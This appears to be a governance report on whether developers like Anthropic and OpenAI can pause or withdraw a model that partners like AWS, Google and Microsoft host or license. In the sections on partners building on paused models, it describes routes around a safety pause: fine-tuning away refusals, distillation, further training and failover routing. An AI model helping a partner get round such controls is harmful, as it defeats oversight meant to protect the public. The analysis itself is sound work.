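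The opposing argument is that the clause never worked as a trigger and invited opportunistic use. Neither chief executive thought much of AGI as a milestone. In 2025 Altman called it "not a super useful term", and Nadella described claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. That March, OpenAI also wrote that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is that gradual, someone has to choose the day on which the contract changes, and the choice will be partly arbitrary.

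Both companies also had a large financial stake in the choice. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica. For every $10 billion of later revenue covered by the deal, verified AGI would have saved OpenAI $2 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. OpenAI's executives thought AGI was close, while Microsoft's chief executive was sceptical. Each may have been sincere, but their views matched their companies' interests.

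This would have been a serious problem for a safety pause. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI because it feared a model was dangerous, Microsoft could have replied that the board just wanted to stop paying. Outsiders would have struggled to tell which was true, and the dispute would have been about whether the model was AGI rather than the urgent question of whether it was safe to run. The panel made a false declaration harder but did not address the opposite risk, that OpenAI would reach AGI and not declare it because it needed Microsoft's goodwill.

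The case against the clause seems stronger. It could have helped OpenAI withhold one kind of model from Microsoft under the 2019 contract, but it was badly suited to an ordinary pause and, after October 2025, nearly useless for one. The April amendment also removed a reason to distrust OpenAI's motives, since the company now owes the same payments whether or not it thinks it has built AGI. If the companies also dropped the guardrails condition, that would be a greater loss.

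## Who runs Claude on partner clouds and who can withdraw it

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, but they don't necessarily run it the same way. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon runs its own copy of the model on servers that Anthropic can't access. Amazon's customers can also buy a very similar service that Anthropic runs. Anthropic could switch off its own service without help, but it would need Amazon's cooperation to take a model off Bedrock.

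### How Claude runs on Bedrock

A company that uses Claude through Bedrock sends each request to an AWS web address, using its AWS login. AWS checks that the account may use the model, runs the request, returns the answer and adds the cost to the company's AWS bill. None of these steps needs a server that Anthropic controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, a guide that compares Bedrock with Anthropic's own service, AWS also sets each customer's usage limits and processes the customer's data.

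Anthropic first has to deliver the model to AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock then makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in a "model deployment account". In programming, a deep copy is a complete and separate duplicate, which keeps working if someone changes or deletes the original. AWS groups its data centres into regions, and each region that offers Bedrock has one deployment account per developer. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and developers have no access to them.

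Anthropic can't log in to a deployment account on AWS, so it couldn't delete Claude from one. AWS offers this restriction as an assurance to customers who worry that a developer might read their prompts. To withdraw Claude, AWS would have to deal with a separate account in every region.

The copy almost certainly includes the weights, although AWS's description mentions only software. The software can't produce answers without the weights, and AWS is describing how it deploys a model that the developer has delivered. The description also mentions training software, which AWS doesn't need to run a finished model. AWS may hold it so that customers can fine-tune some models through Bedrock, but having it doesn't give Amazon permission to train Claude for its own purposes.

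Anthropic could in principle have kept a remote off switch, such as a key that AWS's machines need each time they load the model. AWS describes nothing like this, and it would fit awkwardly with a service that AWS is supposed to operate alone. AWS does restrict its own staff. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model for data security, with exceptions for particular AI models. That may make it hard for an individual engineer to see customers' data, but it doesn't stop Amazon from keeping the service running.

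AWS probably receives new models shortly before they launch. It could hardly have opened access to Claude Mythos Preview on the same day as Google without already having the model in place. So if Anthropic decided to withhold a model in the last few days before launch, AWS might already have a copy.

### Claude Platform on AWS, Vertex AI and Foundry

Anthropic itself runs the service called Claude Platform on AWS. Customers sign up and pay through AWS, which checks the login for each request and forwards the request to Anthropic, which runs the model. AWS's own guide describes this division of work the same way Anthropic does. Anthropic can stop running a model there at any time. AWS can also cut customers off by blocking their logins, but it can't keep the service going without Anthropic.

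The name "Claude Platform on AWS" is a little misleading, because the model may not be running on AWS. Anthropic warns customers that it may send their requests to its "primary cloud", and its *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says that it processes their data outside AWS's boundary. Anthropic also rents most of its computers. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners". A cloud company may therefore own the machines even when Anthropic operates the model, but it normally has no right to open Anthropic's files, just as Microsoft normally has no right to open OpenAI's when OpenAI rents Azure servers.

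Google sells Claude on Vertex AI as a managed service, so customers send requests to Google and never handle the model. Google therefore probably runs the servers and has a working copy, as AWS does for Bedrock. This is an inference from the type of service. Google could instead be forwarding requests to machines that Anthropic operates, and a customer might not notice.

That inference can be wrong, as Microsoft Foundry shows. When Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, customers signed up and paid through Azure, but Anthropic ran the models. Microsoft sold access without needing to run a copy itself. The companies may have changed this arrangement since, so Foundry is the hardest channel to classify.

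| Where the customer buys Claude | Who runs the model and has working weights | Can Anthropic enter the environment? | Who can cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic or AWS |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No | AWS, at Anthropic's request or on its own decision |
| Google Vertex AI | Probably Google | Probably not | Google, and probably not Anthropic directly |
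| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic at launch in 2025, possibly Microsoft now | Yes at launch | Either company at launch |

The same model can be on several of these services at once. For example, AWS's documentation covers Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, and Anthropic lists the model on Claude Platform on AWS. If Anthropic removed it only from the services Anthropic runs, AWS's customers could still use it on Bedrock.

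### What Anthropic can control from outside

Anthropic can't enter Bedrock, but it can set conditions on how AWS offers a model. The best evidence is a rule for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. AWS's *Data retention* says that some developers allow access to a model only if people can review what customers do with it, and that these two models are the only ones on Bedrock with that requirement. A customer must choose a setting that lets AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and lets AWS staff read them. Otherwise, Bedrock lists the model as unavailable and rejects the customer's requests. Anthropic, rather than AWS, decides which customers can be exempt from data retention.

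Amazon accepted a condition and built software to enforce it, even though the condition must put off some customers, particularly banks and hospitals with strict data rules. This suggests that Anthropic has real influence over how AWS sells Anthropic's newest models. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic could make AWS stop selling one, because Anthropic presumably settled the condition before AWS launched Fable 5, when it could still refuse to hand the model over. Once AWS has a copy and customers who depend on it, Anthropic has less to bargain with.

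The same software would make a withdrawal technically easy, though. AWS can already mark a model as unavailable to a particular account and reject that account's requests for it, so it could presumably do the same for every account.

This arrangement also limits what Anthropic can find out. AWS does the reviewing and doesn't share the content with Anthropic. AWS has a setting that let it pass customers' content to developers, but it now calls that a legacy option and shares nothing. AWS may run automated checks for breaches of a developer's policies as well as its own. If a customer on Bedrock found a way to make Claude help with a cyberattack, AWS would be better placed than Anthropic to notice. AWS could presumably warn Anthropic without sharing the content, but Anthropic might then have to decide whether to pause a model without seeing the best evidence.

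Anthropic also recommends Bedrock to some of its most sensitive customers, those that need certain US government security approvals or want AWS to be the only company processing their data. Bedrock is where Anthropic can see least of what customers do with Claude.

### How much business goes through the clouds

Partner cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which cites the company's prospectus. Total revenue for those six months was $16.286 billion, so the marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion, or roughly $43 million a day.

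Sources disagree about which period the 48% covers. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) gave the same figure for January to September, and 47% for 2025. The 48% probably covers the first half of the year, because the revenue figures reported from the October prospectus cover the six months to June.

The $7.8 billion probably overstates the sales that depend on copies run by partners, which Anthropic couldn't switch off alone. Anthropic bills Claude Platform on AWS through AWS Marketplace, so a "cloud marketplace" sale can involve a model that Anthropic operates itself. Sales through Foundry may be similar. The partner-run portion would still be large if Bedrock and Vertex AI supply most of the total.

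### What rights the cloud companies have

Whether Amazon may keep using its copy of Claude depends on its contract with Anthropic. The prospectus describes the arrangement only briefly. As Rijo quoted it, Anthropic sells jointly with the cloud companies, forms "direct contractual relationships" with the customers and pays each cloud company a fee. That makes the cloud companies sound more like shops selling goods on commission than companies with their own licences to the technology.

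If customers' permission to use Claude comes from Anthropic, Anthropic has a useful legal argument in a withdrawal. It could end that permission, and a cloud company that carried on would be selling customers something they had no right to use. But other contracts usually apply too. As the listing for Mythos 5 showed, a customer on Bedrock also buys under its agreement with AWS. On Claude Platform on AWS, customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy, while AWS's service terms govern the service. Any of these documents could promise notice of a withdrawal.

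Anthropic also has commitments to its customers. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), most customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but the company has been moving larger ones to multi-year deals that they can't cancel. These customers guarantee a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. Withdrawing one model probably wouldn't breach such a deal if Anthropic could offer another instead. Withdrawing several at once might leave it owing refunds or damages, but a dispute over money wouldn't give a cloud company the right to keep the models running.

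#### The missing distribution contracts

The contracts with the cloud companies would answer most of these questions, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published them. Its October filing came with 33 exhibits, which Rijo (2026) sorted into groups in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They include financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease, two office leases and documents about pay and voting. None of the groups includes a contract to distribute Claude. However, Rijo's groups add up to only 32 exhibits. Anthropic also amended the filing at least twice before it took effect on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and it could have added exhibits when it did so.

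The absence of these contracts may have an innocent explanation. US rules generally let a company leave out contracts it makes in the ordinary course of business, unless it depends on them substantially. Selling software through a cloud company is ordinary for an AI developer. Anthropic could also argue that it doesn't depend on any single distribution contract, because it divides the 48% among three clouds and could move some customers to its own service.

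Publication might not have helped much. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, including chip prices, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and the amounts of computing capacity required for Amazon's funding. The rules allow a company to remove information that is confidential and not material to investors, and it might well try to remove the details of how a partner has to respond to a withdrawal.

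#### Computing deals are not licences to Claude

In its largest published contracts with the cloud companies, Anthropic is the customer. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036 and at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033. Its commitment to Google was at least $114.5 billion in the October filing and about $121.3 billion in the amended prospectus of 10 November, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

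In these deals, though, Anthropic is the customer buying computing power, so the long end dates show how long it has to pay, not how long anyone may use Claude. When Anthropic announced an expansion of the partnership, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Anthropic had committed to run its models for ten years on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. That commitment doesn't by itself let Amazon run the models, and Anthropic could presumably meet it with whichever models it considered safe.

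Anthropic's computing deals would make a long pause expensive. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, a newsletter article co-written with a bot, that Anthropic has to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, and can end the agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A cloud company would still get this money during a pause, so the computing deals would give it little reason to object.

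#### Models that Anthropic withholds or withdraws

Neither AWS's documentation nor the published accounts of the prospectus describe a right for Amazon, Google or Microsoft to serve a model that Anthropic hasn't released, or to keep serving one that it has withdrawn. Even without the contracts, this is some evidence that no such right exists. If Amazon could demand every model that Anthropic finished, or sell Claude for years against Anthropic's wishes, investors would want to know, because Amazon also makes competing models. Anthropic would have had a legal duty to disclose a risk that large.

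It is unlikely that any of the three has a broad licence to Claude, but a right to keep offering it for some weeks or months after a withdrawal could easily exist. Amazon, for instance, could have negotiated six months to move its customers to another model. Anthropic might consider such a term too routine to mention in a prospectus, and reporters looking for billion-dollar terms might not notice it if it were there.

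Microsoft has a much stronger published claim to OpenAI's models than Amazon has to Claude, with a licence that runs through 2032. If OpenAI tried to withdraw a model, Microsoft could cite that licence as a reason to keep offering it. If Anthropic did the same, Amazon would need to find a reason in a contract that outsiders haven't seen. The difference is greatest for an unreleased model, since Microsoft can at least argue that its licence covers one. Amazon has no published basis for demanding a new Claude model, and it would have nothing to put in the deployment account unless Anthropic delivered one.

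Amazon and Google can't use their non-voting shares to force a release either. Anthropic explained in the prospectus that a company organised by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. The agreements also limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own limit, according to Zinner, but buying more non-voting stock wouldn't give it more say over a pause.

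In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic didn't qualify for a merger investigation, because the companies fell below the legal thresholds for turnover and market share. That November it decided the same about Google's partnership, because Google hadn't gained material influence over Anthropic. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission were more concerned, and warned in a January 2025 report that partnerships of this kind could give cloud companies access to developers' sensitive technical and business information. AWS's copy of Claude is a fairly clear example of such access. But these inquiries were about competition, and they came before the financing agreements that Anthropic signed with Google and Amazon in 2026, so they are little help in working out who would win a dispute over withdrawing Claude.

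### Retiring an old model and suspending a dangerous one

Developers and cloud companies regularly retire models. To see how this differs from an emergency, suppose Anthropic has been selling a model called Pipit for a year through all five services in the table.

In the ordinary case, Anthropic retires Pipit because it is out of date. Suppose Anthropic announces this on 1 March and customers get 60 days' notice on its own service and six months' notice on Bedrock, which is roughly what Anthropic and AWS have promised in the past. Pipit would disappear from Anthropic's service on 30 April and from Bedrock on 1 September. Google and Microsoft would set their own dates.

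For four months, AWS would be running a model that Anthropic itself had stopped offering. If the model is old but harmless, this is convenient for customers, who have time to test a replacement, and the closing dates don't need to match.

Now suppose that on 1 March Anthropic's testers discover that a simple trick makes Pipit give working instructions for a nerve agent, and that their filters can't reliably catch the trick. If AWS insisted on the ordinary six months, Pipit would stay on Bedrock for another 184 days.

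Anthropic's engineers could start with the services it operates, blocking requests for Pipit on its own service and on Claude Platform on AWS that afternoon without asking anyone. They could do the same on Foundry if Anthropic still runs the models there.

To withdraw Pipit from Bedrock, Anthropic would have to call AWS. AWS could probably mark the model as unavailable in each region within hours, but deciding to do so could take longer. AWS would want to know how serious the danger was and what its contracts promised customers. It might offer to refuse new customers immediately but give existing ones 30 days, because a hospital or an airline could have built important software around Pipit. Anthropic would probably regard 30 days as far too long. If their contract lets Anthropic suspend a model in an emergency, AWS would have to comply, but if it includes only the ordinary notice period,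 AWS could honestly believe it was entitled to wait.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Anthropic's sales through all cloud marketplaces totalled about $43 million a day in the first half of 2026, and Pipit would account for only part of that. Amazon would also keep some of the business if customers switched to a different Claude model. Amazon would have more reason to worry about its reputation as a reliable supplier than about lost sales.

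Anthropic would also do better to coordinate the shutdown across all the clouds, unless the danger was so urgent that it couldn't wait even a few hours. Anthropic tells customers that Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock have separate capacity, and that they can set up their software to switch from one to the other if the first fails. This is sensible protection against an outage, but it could undermine a withdrawal. If Anthropic blocked Pipit on its own services before AWS was ready, some customers' software would automatically send the same requests to Bedrock, and the person trying to make a nerve agent could switch by hand.

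Anthropic could also try to fix Pipit instead of withdrawing it, perhaps by adding a better filter. It could install the filter immediately on its own services, but AWS would have to install it on Bedrock, because AWS operates the software there. Until AWS did so, the version on Bedrock might be more dangerous than the one on Anthropic's own services.

The shutdown of June 2026 took only about a day, but Anthropic had a government directive behind it then.

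Switching Pipit off wouldn't remove AWS's copies. In an emergency both companies might prefer to keep them, so that AWS could restore the service quickly once Anthropic had a fix. If Anthropic decided never to bring Pipit back, it would want AWS to delete every copy. AWS could confirm the deletion in writing, but Anthropic couldn't log in to check.

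## Whether a partner could build on a paused developer's work

A partner that still has a paused model could keep running it, fine-tune it, distil it into another model or continue its training. It could instead use what it knows of the developer's research to build a new model. Each option requires different things from the developer, and a company that only hosts a model has fewer of them than one with a licence as broad as Microsoft's.

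| Way of building | What it takes | Host, such as Amazon with Claude | Broad licensee, such as Microsoft with OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the weights | Weights, fine-tuning code, some examples, a few engineers, little computing power | Very probably has the weights and some training software. Permission unknown. | Has rights to the weights and the code, and very probably has copies of released models. |
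| Distilling from outputs | Many answers from the model, a second model to train, moderate computing power | Can produce the answers. Permission unknown. | Can produce the answers, and already distils OpenAI's models. |
| Continuing training from the last delivered model | Weights, training code, large amounts of data or practice tasks, experienced researchers, a lot of computing power | Has its own researchers and chips as well as the weights. Permission unknown. | Has the weights, researchers and chips, but may have to supply its own data and some of the code. |
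| Applying research methods to a new model | Knowledge of the methods, data, a full research team, the most computing power | Learns little about the methods from hosting. | Had rights to the methods under the October 2025 terms. Unclear since April 2026. |

Fine-tuning is the quickest way for a partner to build on a paused model. A few engineers could probably train away the model's refusals within days. They would add little new ability, but a model paused as too dangerous may already have plenty. Microsoft has fine-tuned other companies' models before. Its MAI-DS-R1 was a version of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

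An ordinary customer can try distillation, but a partner with the weights can do it better because it can also see the probabilities behind each answer. Engineers call the model being copied the teacher and the model in training the student. Suppose the student gives "aspirin" and "ibuprofen" an equal chance of being the next word, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. A written answer would show only that the teacher produced "aspirin", but the probabilities would also show how much more likely that word was than "ibuprofen".

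In reverse KL distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher assigns a probability to each word. Training reduces the average gap between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities. In the example, the gap is about 0.51, and it falls to 0.04 if the student's probabilities change to 80% and 20%. The partner has to run the teacher on whatever the student writes, which is much easier with the weights than through a service that returns only finished answers.

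Continuing training takes far more work. Suppose OpenAI halts reinforcement learning on a model called Linnet before sending Microsoft a copy. Microsoft could take the last OpenAI model it received, give it a huge number of tasks, such as repairing faulty programs, and adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. It wouldn't need OpenAI's data, because its own engineers could write the tasks and the scoring. The resulting model might have many of Linnet's abilities without having gone through any of OpenAI's safety tests.

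Extending pre-training, the first stage of training, would be harder. It takes pre-training code and trillions of tokens of data, and OpenAI listed neither among the items Microsoft kept in October 2025. Microsoft has its own data and code, but would have to adapt them to a model that OpenAI designed.

The research route doesn't require an OpenAI model. Much of a developer's advantage comes from knowing what works, such as which text to train on and how to keep a very large training run stable, little of which can be learned from a model's weights. Microsoft may know a good deal of this, because Nadella described Microsoft's intellectual property as on a par with OpenAI's in nearly everything except consumer hardware, according to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella's Dwarkesh interview reveals Microsoft's AI strategy* (2025). Microsoft's engineers would keep that knowledge during a pause, although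 a contract could forbid the company to use a method after a certain date.

### The compute thresholds

Microsoft used to face much tighter restrictions. Its deal with OpenAI barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Goldman and Kahn this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

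The October 2025 terms let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. But if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, the resulting models are subject to compute thresholds. The companies haven't published the figures, which OpenAI described only as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. It is unclear whether Microsoft would have to stop at a threshold or could pass it with OpenAI's consent.

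A fixed threshold becomes more restrictive as training runs grow. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) expected the computing power used for frontier models to rise a thousandfold in three years, or about tenfold a year. At that rate, if the threshold was ten times the largest training run of October 2025, the leading developers would have reached it by about October 2026. If it was a hundred times that run, they would reach it in late 2027, five years before Microsoft's licence ends.

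It also matters whose computing power counts towards the threshold. If the total includes what OpenAI used to train the original model, Microsoft could be close to the limit before it did any training itself. If only Microsoft's own training counts, it could take a model that OpenAI had trained with a huge amount of computing power, train it further and stay well below the threshold. The thresholds would then restrict little except a very large new model built with OpenAI's methods.

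OpenAI and Microsoft didn't mention the thresholds when they announced the amended agreement in April 2026. The companies have very likely scrapped the process for declaring AGI, and if so, the thresholds have lost their original end point. The thresholds may now last as long as the licence, or the companies may have dropped them too. OpenAI still has a commercial reason to want them, because Microsoft is openly building competing models.

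### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft started training its own large model, MAI-1, in 2024, while the old restrictions still applied. The Information described it as large enough to compete with the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Suleyman had just arrived from the start-up Inflection with most of its staff, and Microsoft had paid $650 million for the rights to Inflection's intellectual property. Microsoft used roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a preview version of MAI-1 in 2025, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, while Elon Musk's xAI had used more than 100,000 for its Grok model.

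In June 2026 Microsoft announced seven more models. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and uses 35 billion of them at a time. Microsoft built it from a base model it had trained on 8,192 newer Nvidia chips, according to *MAI-1*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website.

Microsoft says it didn't use other developers' models to make these models. Suleyman wrote that the company trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models" and built every component of its training system itself. The model card, a technical description published with the model, rules out text generated by language models in pre-training. It also describes an effort to remove such text from the data Microsoft had collected, according to The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat*.

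This was a change of approach. Microsoft had distilled its earlier Phi models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. Nadella explained in June, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, that he wanted models with "clean lineage" that Microsoft could license to other companies for further training. If those models contained abilities distilled from OpenAI's, Microsoft would in effect be passing OpenAI's technology to customers who might have no right to it.

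But in the same answer, Nadella said Microsoft had "all the OpenAI IP" and got some of its performance gains from "RKLD", which normally means reverse KL distillation. He said this happened "at the very end", which could mean that Microsoft distils OpenAI's models into its own as a last step, contrary to Suleyman's account. But Nadella also said Microsoft had "effectively two frontiers", its own and OpenAI's, so he may have meant that it distils OpenAI's models into separate models for its products. The second reading seems somewhat likelier, because distilling OpenAI's models into the ones Microsoft licenses to others would defeat the purpose he had just described. Either way, Microsoft was distilling OpenAI's models in June 2026 and evidently believed its licence allowed this.

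Microsoft's claim also doesn't rule out help from OpenAI's research. A model can have clean data and newly written code even if its designers learned from OpenAI's confidential methods. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft's designers did. Suleyman told Semafor that some of the techniques behind the earlier models came from open-source work.

### MAI-Base-2 and the quarter of the computing power

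Microsoft's strongest model so far is MAI-Base-2. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) distinguishes what the company announced on 15 October from what Suleyman reportedly told staff. Microsoft announced that it had pre-trained the model on about 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips over 38 days in August and September. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion at a time. Microsoft was still doing the later training needed to make it a usable product, and gave no release date.

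The comparison with OpenAI comes from a staff meeting the same day. Suleyman said the new model was better than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's report. Microsoft compared MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's base model for GPT-5.6, code-named Spud, rather than with the finished product, and privately tested how well each could recognise and predict patterns. Suleyman also said the comparison relied on technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models, so even if OpenAI's technology played no part in the training, Microsoft's access to it helped the company judge the result.

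Microsoft published a score on 22 November, after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers report how well their models predict text. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next, with the minus sign dropped, so a lower score is better. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft reported 0.819 on OpenAI's test data for what appears to be the same model, according to 新浪网's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that score is equivalent to giving the correct token a 44% chance every time.

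*Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Suleyman described this score as "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a more modest claim than telling staff that Microsoft's model was better. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about 0.91 and its newest models below 0.8, so Microsoft seems to have roughly matched Spud but remained behind OpenAI's best. The score doesn't help outsiders check the claim about computing power, because they don't know how much OpenAI used.

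### Whether Microsoft would need the withheld model

A partner with a laboratory this strong has less reason to fight over a withheld model. Microsoft seems to plan to switch to another model if it loses access to one. On the July 2026 earnings call, Nadella said that "every model is substitutable" in Microsoft's new system, and that customers must be able to carry on "if a given model goes away", according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. He was talking about cybersecurity, the ability that led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra a few days later. He said Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost, although Microsoft had combined its model with software that coordinates several AI agents.

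Microsoft also has ordinary business reasons for wanting to depend less on its suppliers. Ali Farhadi, who leads its superintelligence team, told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission. Suleyman wants to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" what Microsoft pays Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*.

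A withheld model is likely to be the developer's best, and its most dangerous abilities may be the ones a partner's own models lack. Predicting text well doesn't guarantee a good product. Microsoft could save months by distilling or further training an OpenAI model instead of waiting for its own laboratory to catch up.

The length of the pause therefore matters a lot. If OpenAI paused for two weeks, Microsoft couldn't build a comparable model from scratch in time, since pre-training alone took 38 days for MAI-Base-2. But it could fine-tune an OpenAI model it already had. If the pause lasted a year, Microsoft might reach similar abilities without using anything from OpenAI.

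If Microsoft built a model independently while OpenAI was paused, that would be competition, and it would be misleading to call it getting around the pause. A reasonable test of independence is whether Microsoft could have made the model if OpenAI had never given it anything. A fine-tuned, distilled or further trained version of an OpenAI model fails this test, so making one would carry on OpenAI's work under the licence. MAI-Base-2 passes if Microsoft's account of its lineage is right. A new model built with OpenAI's confidential methods is harder to classify, because Microsoft might have discovered the same methods later by itself.

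OpenAI could use its contract to object to a model that Microsoft built from OpenAI's technology, but it has no say over one that Microsoft built independently. If Microsoft had distilled an OpenAI model before OpenAI withdrew it, OpenAI could stop Microsoft from using the distilled model only if the contract covered models derived from OpenAI's as well as the originals.

An independent model with the same dangerous abilities, though, is no safer for the public than a copy of OpenAI's. Even if the pause worked exactly as the contract intended and Microsoft handed back every file, it might delay the danger by only a few months.

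### Whether Amazon and Google may build on Claude

Amazon and Google have most of what they would need to build on Claude. They have their own researchers and computing power, and probably working copies of the weights.

Amazon's and Google's distribution contracts with Anthropic don't seem to be public, so it is unknown whether either company is allowed to train on Claude or distil from it. AI developers' standard terms usually forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competitor, and Anthropic would have little reason to give either company more freedom than an ordinary customer. But large investors can bargain for special terms. Amazon might, for example, have the right to fine-tune Claude for its own products but not to distil it into a competing model.

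Anthropic would also find it harder to detect a breach by a host than by a customer. A customer who wanted to distil Claude through Anthropic's own service would have to send a huge number of questions, which Anthropic could notice. AWS could produce the answers on machines that Anthropic can't access, so Anthropic would have to rely mainly on its contract and AWS's good faith.

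## What happened when developers and partners disagreed

Developers and their partners have disagreed over when to release a model, how to use it and whether to withdraw it. No partner in the cases below deployed a model in defiance of a safety pause that the developer had declared. Microsoft came closest in 2022 and 2023, when it gave the public access to an unreleased OpenAI model, reportedly against OpenAI's advice.

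| Case | Who could run the model | What the developer wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, 2022–23 | Microsoft | More training before release | Microsoft went ahead. |
| Claude Mythos, from April 2026 | Amazon, and probably Google | Access for a small approved group only | The clouds appear to have kept to the limit. |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon, and probably Google | To keep selling it, until the US government intervened | AWS announced the shutdown about four hours after the government's directive. |
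| Claude in US military systems, 2026 | The Pentagon and its contractors | To keep two limits on use | The Pentagon rejected the limits and ordered Claude's removal, but went on using it for months. |

### GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the public in February 2023. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release until March. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. After the launch, the chatbot argued with some early users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns.

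The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but Nadella's account is compatible with theirs. He told Wired that Microsoft hadn't launched the chatbot on the first day he saw it with GPT-4, because the company had to build a "safety harness". HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready* also quotes him as saying that Microsoft "couldn't do all the alignment in the lab". Nadella was defending the timing as Microsoft's deliberate choice and did not confirm that OpenAI had objected to it. The Journal's sources also mentioned a commercial motive, saying that some Microsoft executives had misgivings about when OpenAI had launched ChatGPT the previous autumn.

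OpenAI seems to have given advice rather than claimed a right to stop the launch, so the episode is weak evidence of what Microsoft would do if OpenAI told it to stop. It is much better evidence about custody, because Microsoft had enough access to an unreleased model to build a product on it and offer that product to the public.

#### The test in India and the Deployment Safety Board

By then the two companies had a joint body for reviewing models, the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a response to the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". They had set up the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4.

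In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 quietly on Bing users in India, against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. This account comes from Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 and based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had publicly tested the chatbot in India the previous November, and that users had already complained about its behaviour. This is separate evidence that the test took place, but it doesn't confirm that the chatbot used GPT-4 then or that Microsoft skipped the review. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 doesn't contradict The New Yorker, because the review could have come after the Indian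 test and before the wider launch.

If the account is right, Microsoft was running GPT-4 for the public about four months before OpenAI released it, much earlier than a partner would need just to prepare for a launch. A joint board can hold a partner back only if the partner has to wait for its answer, and in India Microsoft apparently didn't wait. A test on members of the public carries some of the same risks as a release, though Microsoft might have argued that a small test wasn't a "deployment".

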